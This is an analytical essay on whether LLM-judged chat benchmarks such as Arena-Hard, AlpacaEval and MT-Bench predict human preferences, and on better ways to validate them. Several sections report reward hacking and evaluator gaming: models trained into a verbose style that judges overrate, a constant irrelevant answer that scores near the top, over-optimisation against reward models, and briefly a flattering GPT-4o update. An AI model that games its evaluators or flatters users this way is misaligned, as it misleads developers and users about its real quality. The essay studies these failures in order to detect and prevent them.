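The most direct test comes from research on search engines, where language models also stand in for human assessors. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) studied systems that research teams had entered in a 2024 competition run by TREC, a long-established series of search evaluations. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for a query. Human assessors and Umbrela, an LLM evaluator, separately grade the documents for relevance. Each set of grades gives a system a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the most relevant documents first. When ranking the top 60 systems, the human and Umbrela scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.84, which means they disagreed on the order of about 8% of pairs of systems.

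The team then simulated what would happen if everyone built Umbrela into their own system. They reordered each system's results by Umbrela's grades, then scored the new lists with Umbrela's grades and with the human grades. Tau fell to 0.63, with 18% of pairs in a different order, and among the top 20 systems it was only 0.44. Twelve systems had Umbrela scores above 0.95, which is close to perfect, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human grades.

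Reordering improved the results according to the human grades, so a team would be right to adopt it. But Umbrela greatly overstated how good the results had become, and it became much worse at identifying the best system.

Some of the fall in tau probably comes from range restriction, because systems that all sort their results in the same way become more alike. The 0.44 is especially hard to interpret, since Dietz and colleagues give no tau for the top 20 before reordering. Range restriction can't explain the inflated scores, though. One of the original systems, which contained an LLM evaluator, already had an inflated score without any simulation, with 0.81 from Umbrela but 0.63 from the human assessors.

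The simulation is an extreme case because the same evaluator did both jobs, but chat developers can come close to it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trains models on UltraFeedback, a set of LLM-labelled preferences, and reports their scores on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which all use LLM judges. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) tests its models on the same three benchmarks and notes that Arena-Hard closely matches the Arena ranking. But it uses GPT-4o as the judge, while the published correlation was measured with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, on models that nobody had trained with Arena-Hard in mind.

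### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation shows that models with higher scores tend to be better. A developer who trains for the score also needs the model to improve when training raises its score. The correlation may not survive such training, just as the length of the queue outside a restaurant stops being a good guide to its food once owners pay people to stand in line.

Suppose a model's benchmark score is its quality plus a bonus for a style that the judge likes. Across existing models, quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the bonus has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the two are uncorrelated. The benchmark's correlation with quality is then 0.96 (10/√109). A developer could still raise a model's score by 6 points through style alone, and the correlation would not reveal it. If many developers did this to different degrees, and the standard deviation of the bonus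 grew to 10 points, the correlation among the new models would fall to 0.71. If every developer gained the same 6 points, the ranking would stay as accurate as before, but the higher scores would not reflect better quality.

The damage could be greater than this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka showing that the correlation among the very highest scorers depends on whether an extreme score is more likely to come from extreme quality or from an extreme error in the measure. As extreme errors become more common, this correlation falls towards zero, where raising the score further doesn't improve quality, and then turns negative, where raising it makes quality worse. A validation study of 20 ordinary models provides little evidence about which case applies, because extreme errors may not appear until someone looks for them.

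*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a reward model's predictions of human preference. With enough training against an imperfect reward model, performance fell as measured by a stronger one. The stronger reward model was also a program, so the experiments show that two automatic measures can stop agreeing. They are only indirect evidence that people would have liked the answers less.

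### Asking for more detail

Li and colleagues tried to raise scores on Arena-Hard without any training. They gave three models simple instructions about style and ran the benchmark again. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. (A token is a word or part of a word, and Markdown is the notation that produces headers, bold text and lists.)

| Instruction | Average tokens per answer | Score | Score with style control |
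|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail raised the score by 9 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4-0314 on the published leaderboard. With style control, the detailed version scored about 2 points below the original. The same instruction raised the scores of the other two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, by only 2.5 and 1.4 points. With style control, it lowered both scores by 4.3 points.

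Li and colleagues tried a few simple instructions on three models, and none succeeded in gaming the style-controlled scores. They conclude that nobody can game these scores by manipulating length or Markdown, which is a broader claim than their test supports. Training can try far more variations than a one-line instruction, and it can find habits that style control doesn't measure. Telling Gemini to be chatty, for example, lowered its style-controlled score from 75.5 to 61.5. Style control didn't remove that loss, so it might also fail to remove a gain from a manner that the judge rates highly.

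Nobody asked people to compare the answers either. Some of the extra detail may have been useful. If so, the rise in the original score reflected a real improvement, which style control removed.

### What training for preferences changes

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took a chatbot's answers to Arena-Hard, made one kind of change to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

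| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The experiment shows that this judge's score depends little on accuracy, so a developer training for it would gain much more from adjusting tone and length than from getting facts right. Voters might also penalize sarcasm more than a single mistake in a long answer, so the result doesn't show that the judge's scores conflict with their preferences. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap judge even in 2024, and current judges may detect more errors.

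The same paper compares versions of Llama-3-8B before and after preference optimization with UltraFeedback. The first column of the table names the data used in an earlier stage of training, and the last three columns show results on tests with known answers.

| Earlier training data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
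| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie version more than doubled its Arena-Hard score and became safer, but it lost some world knowledge, as did the other two versions. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. One such 8-billion-parameter model outranked GPT-4 by writing in a verbose, didactic and blandly polite style, which Feuer and colleagues call "stylistic reward hacking".

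Zheng and colleagues had read a similar pattern in LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench and MMLU scores the opposite way, as a sign that MT-Bench detects improvements that exams miss. Neither team asked people to compare the models before and after training. A chatbot can become more helpful without learning any new facts, so a gain on the chat benchmark can reflect real improvement even if the exam score stays flat or falls.

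Human votes exist for some models trained on preferences, and they suggest that the agreement can weaken after such training. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' Arena scores with the scores that five reward models gave their answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. The two were strongly correlated overall, but the reward models overrated certain chatbots, all of which had gone through preference training. They sometimes placed one of these, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, above models with much higher Arena scores. AlpacaEval's own leaderboard showed a similar pattern, despite its reported correlation of 0.98 with the Arena.

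The team measured the error by comparing Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with GPT-4o-mini. They calculated the difference between the win rates implied by a reward model and by the Arena scores, then divided it by the largest possible difference. The error ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. For example, if voters preferred Gemma's answers 40% of the time, an error of 0.64 would mean that the reward model gave Gemma a 78% win rate.

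Zhu and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by adjusting the overrated chatbot's scores until its win rate matched its win rate in the Arena, then training on the adjusted preferences. The correction requires an Arena score for at least one overrated chatbot, so a developer who uses it still needs some human votes.

The agreement sometimes survives further training. In *RSI Arena*, WildBench and Arena-Hard ranked ten newly trained chatbots much as people did. Perhaps a benchmark usually ranks models as people would when they have all had similar training, and misranks them mainly when one was trained heavily on LLM preferences and another wasn't. The evidence from Gemma fits this explanation, but a few overrated chatbots aren't enough to confirm it.

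### Constant answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that a program that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt can come close to the top of a chat benchmark, where it should come last, if that answer exploits the judge's weaknesses. The program had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best real model on the Arena-Hard paper's leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 79.3.

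This is deliberate cheating, and it is easy to detect because anyone who read two of the answers would see that they were identical. However, the paper warns that a cheat could have a language model write less obvious versions. The result also shows that a high correlation guarantees little, since AlpacaEval ranked 38 ordinary models almost exactly as voters did but gave a very high score to a useless program.

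AlpacaEval already corrected for length, but this didn't prevent the cheating. The three benchmark teams don't appear to have published a specific fix since. Arena-Hard's style control can't directly penalise irrelevant answers.

Better instructions for the judge may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on agents that improve themselves using an LLM judge's verdicts. The team revised the judge over six rounds. Changing what its instructions said about content brought no progress in rounds two to five, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output. The team concluded that an LLM judge should never have the final word and that fixed rules should be able to overrule it. Such rules would work against constant answers, since a short program can reject them. They would help less with a polished but dull travel blog post, because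 no fixed rule can identify one.

Dietz and colleagues suggest keeping the judge and its instructions secret, changing judges regularly, and reserving one family of models for evaluation only. Arena-Hard's prompts and code are public, which lets outsiders check the results but also lets developers train against the benchmark.

### Training on Arena data

A dispute over the Arena's data raises the question of whether voters also prefer a model more when its Arena-Hard score rises. Singh, Nan and colleagues studied how much companies benefit from receiving more of the Arena's prompts. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

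| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Relative gain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 82% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, which is a 112% increase relative to the starting rate, the figure widely quoted. The gain is still very large, equivalent to about 200 Elo points if human voters had produced the same win rates.

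Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted narrowly to the Arena. But as with LLaMA-7B, flat MMLU scores are also consistent with real improvement in conversation. The rest of the training mix included mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, so Arena data may have been better training for answering people's requests.

Arena objected that the experiment measured nothing on the Arena itself. It used Arena-Hard, which has a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes, and is therefore, according to Arena, "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The critics had justified using Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with the Arena ranking. But that figure comes from a version with style control and a different judge and reference model, and it was calculated on 20 models that nobody had trained for the test. In later conference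 slides, Singh and colleagues keep the experiment but mention only a "high correlation". They describe overfitting as a risk in one heading, but still write on another slide that more data "enables overfitting to the Arena".

Arena's objection is correct, but it also applies to the normal use of Arena-Hard. The benchmark's makers, most of them from the Arena's own team, recommend it to developers as a fast and reliable predictor of how models will perform. A developer who fine-tunes a model, sees its Arena-Hard score rise by, say, 2 percentage points and expects voters to like it better is making the same inference as the critics who reported a gain of 26 points. If Arena's objection is right, neither gain is evidence of how the model would do in the Arena.

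The experiment could still be right about the direction of the effect. In the search experiment, adopting the evaluator's preferences improved the results by human standards, though by much less than the evaluator's scores indicated. Voters might have preferred the model trained on Arena data by 200 points, by 20, or not at all. Entering the three models on the Arena would show which.

How well Arena-Hard can substitute for the Arena therefore depends on how the developer trained and selected the model. Li and colleagues measured the correlation under conditions close to running the benchmark once on a few finished models that weren't trained with it in mind. Picking the highest-scoring of twenty versions makes it more likely that the score overstates how much people would like the model, much as private testing does with voters' ratings. The correlation is least informative about a model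 trained on an LLM's preferences and prompts from the Arena, because that training would raise the score whether or not people liked the answers more.

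## Other ways to validate a chat benchmark

Benchmark makers usually compare their scores with existing votes on models they already know. They could keep the Arena ranking as the criterion but test the benchmark on models that appear later, including models whose developers trained them to score well on it. They could also check other evidence, such as whether the score falls when someone adds a mistake to an answer, or whether customers get their problems solved.

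### Predicting the ranks of later models

A forecast only counts if its maker publishes it before the result is known. For a chat benchmark, this would take four steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the judge, the reference model, the version of the Arena ranking and the statistic, and publish them all.
2. Run the benchmark on each new model before the model has an Arena score.
3. Publish a forecast for every pair of models, giving the probability that the first will rank higher.
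4. Once each model has enough votes, score all the forecasts, for instance with the Brier score.

Nobody can choose a design to fit votes that don't exist yet, so this test avoids the selection that inflates correlations reported at release.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes a test of this kind on past data. Its researchers collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and wrote a program, BenchPress, that estimates a model's missing scores from its known ones. For each of 27 models, they gave the program only data from before the model's release, plus five of the model's scores. Its predictions of the remaining scores had a median error of 4.83 points, hardly worse than the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random. But BenchPress predicts benchmark scores rather than votes, and the researchers already had the true scores when they designed the program.

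*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) came closer to real forecasting. The team collected 79 experimental results from 52 papers as they appeared, and had language models predict the results before search engines indexed the papers. They discarded any prediction when the model had found the paper. The nearest equivalent for chat benchmarks is *RSI Arena*, which tested WildBench and Arena-Hard on newer chatbots.

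A forecast also has to be more accurate than an easy guess. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines whether LLMs can predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test, in which a company shows each version to a random share of visitors. Published collections of such tests consist mostly of successful changes, so a judge can be right about 75% to 85% of the time by always picking the changed page, without evaluating either one. Similarly, a new model from a leading company will usually outrank an old one. If always picking the newer model is right for 80% of pairs, a benchmark that is right for 82% adds very little.

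The forecasts would cost about $20 per model for Arena-Hard, and Arena visitors would supply the votes for free. The main difficulty is the time needed to collect enough pairs. To show that a benchmark orders near pairs correctly 60% of the time rather than 50%, a team would need about 200 independent pairs for an 80% chance of a clear result. In practice it would need more, because pairs that share a model aren't independent.

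A frozen benchmark also goes out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested models on tasks whose questions have dates and found that older results predicted future performance less accurately than recent ones. The judge may change too, even if the team doesn't touch it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without telling users. A team can avoid that problem by using a judge with downloadable weights.

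### Comparing changes instead of models

A developer who fine-tunes a model and sees its score rise needs to know whether people will like the new version better than the old one. Even a benchmark that perfectly predicts how people rank different companies' models doesn't show this directly. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team needs to collect many past changes to its product and check whether those that raised the test score also improved measures of user behavior.

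Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, borrows this idea from medicine. Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as blood pressure that responds sooner than the outcome that matters to patients. A surrogate can predict that outcome even when improving the surrogate doesn't improve the outcome. For example, patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. A large randomised trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

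The statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a trustworthy surrogate. The most demanding one is that the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

This condition requires that treated and untreated patients with the same value of the surrogate do equally well. It failed for the heart drugs because they could also cause other, fatal disturbances of rhythm. For a chat benchmark, T would be a change in training, S the judge's score for an answer and Y a person's verdict on it. The condition would fail if the change in training made answers more flattering in a way that people liked but that didn't affect the judge's score.

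Schultzberg proves that meeting Prentice's condition in every experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the effects of changes. Suppose every change to a chatbot affects users only through the length of its answers, but some groups of users like longer answers and others dislike them. The condition can hold within each group, yet a developer who knows that a change makes answers longer still can't tell whether the next group will be happier. Conversely, a change might make answers more accurate, which only the judge notices, and friendlier, which only people notice. If the two effects always grew together, the judge's score would predict people's reactions without measuring what caused them.

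*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also treats LLM judges' scores as surrogates that need calibration. In Schultzberg's work the outcome is usually something an A/B test measures, but the method works equally well if the outcome is a blind human vote. A developer would make a few dozen changes of the kinds it normally makes and measure how each one shifts the benchmark score. For each change, people would then compare the old and new versions' answers without knowing which was which. Finally, the developer would fit a line,

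shift in human win rate = a + b × shift in benchmark score,

and check its predictions on changes left out of the fit.

Here is an invented example with six changes. The last column is the new version's win rate over the old one, minus 50%.

| Change | Shift in benchmark score | Shift in human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors in the training data | +2 | +1 |
| Add worked solutions | +6 | +4 |
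| Add expert-written answers | +10 | +7 |
| Use more headings | +3 | +1 |
| Ask for more detail | +6 | 0 |
| Train for the judge's favourite style | +9 | −1 |

The line fitted to all six changes has a slope of 0.36, and the squared correlation is only 0.15. The line predicts that a 6-point rise in score will raise the human win rate by 2 points. Of the two changes that raised the score by 6 points, adding worked solutions raised the win rate by 4 points and asking for detail did not raise it. The slope is 0.75 for the three changes to content and −0.33 for the three changes to style, so larger rises in score from style changes went with worse results among voters. A developer with these data could trust the benchmark when improving content but not when adjusting style.

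Mixing different kinds of change can also create a correlation that doesn't hold within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change in which shifts in the score predict nothing, but the squared correlation across both classes is 0.81. This can happen if one class consists of switches to a much better model, which raise both measures, and the other consists of small prompt edits, which raise neither. The team should therefore decide which changes belong together before looking at the results.

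### Noise, biased judges and what the rule costs

Small changes are hard to measure, so noise weakens the observed relationship, as it does for near pairs. In one of Schultzberg's examples, changes to a support chatbot have true effects on the test and on the outcome with a squared correlation of 0.6. Noise makes up a fifth of the variation in the measured test effects and half of the variation in the measured outcomes, so the chatbot's team would observe a squared correlation of only 0.24 (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5). Because the team knows roughly how noisy each measurement is, it can subtract the noise from the measured variances and get an estimate close to 0.6.

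He then works out when the team could safely release a change without an A/B test. In the same example, the test effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a measurement error of 1 point. If the team accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change does no good or does harm, it can release changes that raise the test score by at least 2.94 points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.02. Even with a true correlation of 0.77 between changes (the square root of 0.6), these rules settle only about 20% of cases, and the other 80% still need an A/B test on real users.

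Bias in a judge can do more damage than noise. Suppose 63% of the old version's answers and 65% of the new version's are good. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version's style is less familiar. It also passes 5% of the bad answers from each version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 63% | 65% |
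| Answers that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. More prompts would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. People have to check samples of both versions' answers to find the bias.

Schultzberg tried the full method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that tested several headlines for each article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 tests, differences in rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, after correction for noise. To be accepted without a test, a headline's rating had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so none were accepted. This shows that the method can avoid approving changes when the evidence is weak. It is only limited evidence against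 LLM judges, because a headline can attract clicks by being unclear.

*RSI Arena* already provides some evidence of this kind about chat benchmarks. Its ten chatbots all started from the same base model, and subtracting the base model's score from all ten doesn't alter their order. Its correlations for WildBench and Arena-Hard therefore also measure how well the two benchmarks ranked ten changes to that model. The changes were complete training runs by different AI agents, though, and most developers make smaller changes that are harder to tell apart.

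The human votes would be affordable. About 2,500 decided votes per change would give a standard error of 1 point. At the five cents a vote that Ni and colleagues assumed, the votes for 100 changes would cost $12,500. A developer would probably spend far more making the 100 versions of the model. Even 100 changes may be too few to support a reliable rule. In Schultzberg's simulations, rules estimated from 100 changes exceeded their 5% target for bad releases in a fifth of cases, while rules estimated from 400 did so in 6%.

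Using the rule also means the team stops collecting evidence on whether it works, because the team no longer tests the changes it releases on the score alone. If developers learn to raise the score without improving the product, nobody will notice. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of these changes anyway.

### Making answers worse on purpose

A benchmark maker can test a judge in an afternoon, without any voters, by damaging answers and checking that their scores fall. The damage should be an error that everyone would agree is a fault, such as a wrong dose, a reversed conclusion or a missing step in a recipe. It should leave length and formatting unchanged so that the judge can't detect it from the answer's appearance. Some versions should contain one error and others several, because a sound score should keep falling as answers get worse. A run of Arena-Hard costs about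 $20, so testing five damaged versions of one model's answers would cost about $100.

The judge in Feuer and colleagues' experiment changed scores in the right direction, lowering them for both a false fact and a sarcastic tone, but it penalised the false fact far less. The program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt was a more extreme test, and AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all failed it.

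Another way to test a benchmark is to make changes that should not affect its results. Norman and colleagues showed 21 LLM judges from nine companies each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose each position almost exactly half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts, yet its reliability was 0.992 out of 1 when the team repeated the test. A judge that always chose the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent but useless, so getting the same ranking when a benchmark is repeated doesn't show that the ranking is right.

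The team also found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and which answer was longer. That would be a great improvement on the judges of 2023, but Norman and colleagues caution that the result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. Longer answers are often better, so a good judge's verdicts may well correlate with length. Padding an answer with repetition, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a clearer test because the longer version can't be better.

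These tests cover only the faults that someone thinks to insert. A judge could catch a wrong date that a researcher added and still miss the plausible mistakes that language models make on their own.

### Checking judges against correct answers

Benchmark makers can also test a judge on pairs of answers that experts or programs have already marked right or wrong. Norman and colleagues tested the 21 judges on three collections: 2,391 human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The JudgeBench items include mathematics and coding problems, and their labels mark the correct answer rather than the one people like. The team ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

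| Judge | MT-Bench rank | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench rank | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0.511 | 2 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.489 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 0.465 | 20 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 0.451 | 18 | 0.309 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 0.430 | 5 | 0.715 |

(Some passages of the paper put Llama 19th on JudgeBench, which is its place by raw percentage of agreement.)

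Someone choosing a judge by its agreement with human preferences would pick Llama 3.3 70B over MiniMax M2.7, although MiniMax is much better at recognising a correct answer. Across all 21 judges, Spearman's rho between the published ranks is 0.50 for MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and 0.89 for JudgeBench and RewardBench.

Some of the disagreement arises because the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench. All 21 have a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, so Llama ranks 12 places above MiniMax with a lead of only 0.035. On JudgeBench, MiniMax leads by 0.432, which is far too much to be chance even with 350 items. The strongest judges did well on both, so a benchmark maker doesn't have to choose between a judge that agrees with people and one that recognises correct answers.

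Norman and colleagues also warn that percent agreement makes judges look better than they are, because a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement were one third. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage excludes and kappa seems to include. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to 66%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49 with the same chance agreement.

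The team wrote down seven predictions before testing the newest judges, and published the one that failed. It had expected RewardBench to be useless for measuring kappa, because the standard software always shows the preferred answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. When the team randomised the order, RewardBench separated the judges well. Anyone who builds a set of labelled answers has to check for patterns like this that reveal the label.

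A test like this needs no new labels, and each judge has to read only a few hundred pairs. But it evaluates judges rather than chat models, and it doesn't measure whether a correct answer was kind or easy to follow. Norman and colleagues recommend testing every judge on at least two collections, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so judges that normally reason before answering might do better in practice.

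### Recruiting the people who matter

If a company wants to know whether a chatbot suits nurses or people over 70, it can recruit a panel of them to test it. The panel should include enough people from each group to report their results separately. Panelists should write their own requests and compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. PRISM and HUMAINE both worked roughly like this, and both found differences between groups that don't show up in an overall ranking.

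Hiding the models' names matters because people may rate a model on what they have heard about it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. In the same study, three people marked some of the participants' work using the instructions given to an LLM judge. The judge's marks followed the human consensus more closely for work produced with Claude models than with GPT models. Such uneven accuracy can reverse a comparison between two versions.

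Good panels are expensive, mostly because each group needs its own sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a group prefers one model 54% of the time, a company needs about 1,200 decided comparisons from that group, or about 7,200 for six groups. Experts cost more than ordinary users and are harder to find. A panel also shares some of the Arena's weaknesses, since its members may like a wrong answer. Experts with time to check the facts are less likely to make that mistake, so they are worth paying for when the subject is medicine or law.

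### Measuring what happens in real use

Companies with a working product can measure whether an answer helped, rather than which answer people like. In Schultzberg's example of a support chatbot, the benchmark measures whether each reply is correct under company policy. The outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer getting in touch again within seven days.

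Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe how Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, improves its support chatbots. The bank measures how well LLM judges agree with human raters, uses the judges to improve the chatbots quickly, and then runs large A/B tests. For questions about card delivery, the tests showed a 37-point rise in Net Promoter Score, a measure of how likely customers are to recommend the service. This is strong evidence that the chatbot improved, but weaker evidence that the judges are reliable, because a judge that approves both good and bad changes could also have approved this one.

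*SkillChain* (2026) evaluates a new version of a shopping assistant that answers questions about pictures. An LLM judge and blind human raters both favoured the new version. In a one-week A/B test with about 80,000 daily users in the test group, the share of users who interacted with the assistant rose by 1.92 percentage points, and people spent 2.85 seconds longer with it. These measures agree, but one successful version can't show whether the judge would also have identified a bad one. To find out, the company would need to compare the measures across many versions, including some that the judge rated poorly.

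An outcome can also be a poor measure of what the company cares about. People may spend longer with an assistant because they enjoy it or because they can't get a clear answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to show that their outcome is a valid measure of what they want to change, and gives time on task as an example of a proxy. GPT-4o's flattering update did well with users in live tests before OpenAI withdrew it, so user satisfaction alone isn't a sufficient measure either.

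A/B tests are slow and need a lot of users. To detect a rise in task success from 70% to 71%, a company needs about 33,000 users for each version. The result also applies only to that company's product, customers and version of the model. A company shouldn't run an A/B test if the new version might give dangerous advice, because half of the users in the test would get that version.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

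Each of these designs tests a particular use of a benchmark, so a result that supports one use may be irrelevant to another. Freiesleben traces this view to the psychologist Samuel Messick, whose account Michael Kane later refined. On their account, researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than the test once and for all. They do this by stating the assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion and giving evidence for each.

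Suppose a developer wants to release version B of a chatbot because it scored 3 points higher than version A on Arena-Hard. The argument needs at least these assumptions:

- the 3-point gap is larger than the noise
- the judge prefers B's answers for reasons that users share
- Arena-Hard's technical prompts resemble what these users ask
- B's training didn't teach it to please the judge
- users who prefer B's answers are better off with them

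A correlation of 0.93 with the Arena offers some support for the second assumption and very little for the others. A developer who lists these assumptions can see which evidence is missing and how much it would cost to collect.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the same idea to AI evaluation in general. They object to grand claims that rest on narrow benchmarks, and ask, for example, whether a strong mathematics score shows broad reasoning ability or just skill at mathematics tests. Their framework distinguishes five kinds of validity, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises as follows:

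| Kind of validity | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Construct | Does the test measure the thing it claims to measure? |
| Content | Does it cover every important part of that thing? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? |
| Criterion | Does the score correlate with an accepted standard? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? |

A benchmark maker who reports only a correlation with the Arena has addressed criterion validity but left most other kinds of validity untested. Researchers can learn a good deal about a test without a ranking to compare it with. The paper on loss of control left out criterion validity because there is no accepted standard for the risks it examined, and judged the evidence by construct, content and external validity instead.

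Some philosophers and psychologists think this approach makes validity too broad. Denny Borsboom and others object that it mixes measurement with the ethics of using a test, which makes it hard to say where validity is established. Freiesleben adds that the approach does little to help work out what an abstract ability such as reasoning is. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, which defines an ability by its relations to other abilities. The objection is serious for a benchmark that claims to measure how well models answer people in general. It matters less to a company with a narrow purpose, which can define success as solving the customer's problem without a second contact and needs no theory of good answers to do so.

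Few benchmark makers give evidence this complete. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 mostly recent benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and that count included makers who merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Of the papers, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so its findings may not apply to the ones developers quote most.

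Bean and colleagues offer a checklist based on eight recommendations, including precisely defining the ability being tested, analysing models' errors and describing any human raters. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, but suggest that makers explain the ones they skip. The evidence a chat benchmark needs most depends on how its score will be used.

| Use of the score | Evidence it needs |
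|---|---|
| Predict a new model's place on the Arena | Forecasts published before the votes, with separate results for near pairs |
| Choose between versions of one model | Past changes of the same kind, with shifts in score and in blind human win rate |
| Claim that a model answers people better, not just that it is more capable | Discriminant tests, with general capability held fixed |
| Claim that a model's answers are more accurate | Answers with known errors, and a judge tested on correctness labels |
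| Choose a chatbot for a particular group | A blind panel from that group, using its own requests |
| Release changes without testing them on users | A long record of changes and real outcomes, plus random checks |
| Rule out dangerous advice | Direct tests of that failure, on enough prompts to find it if it is rare |
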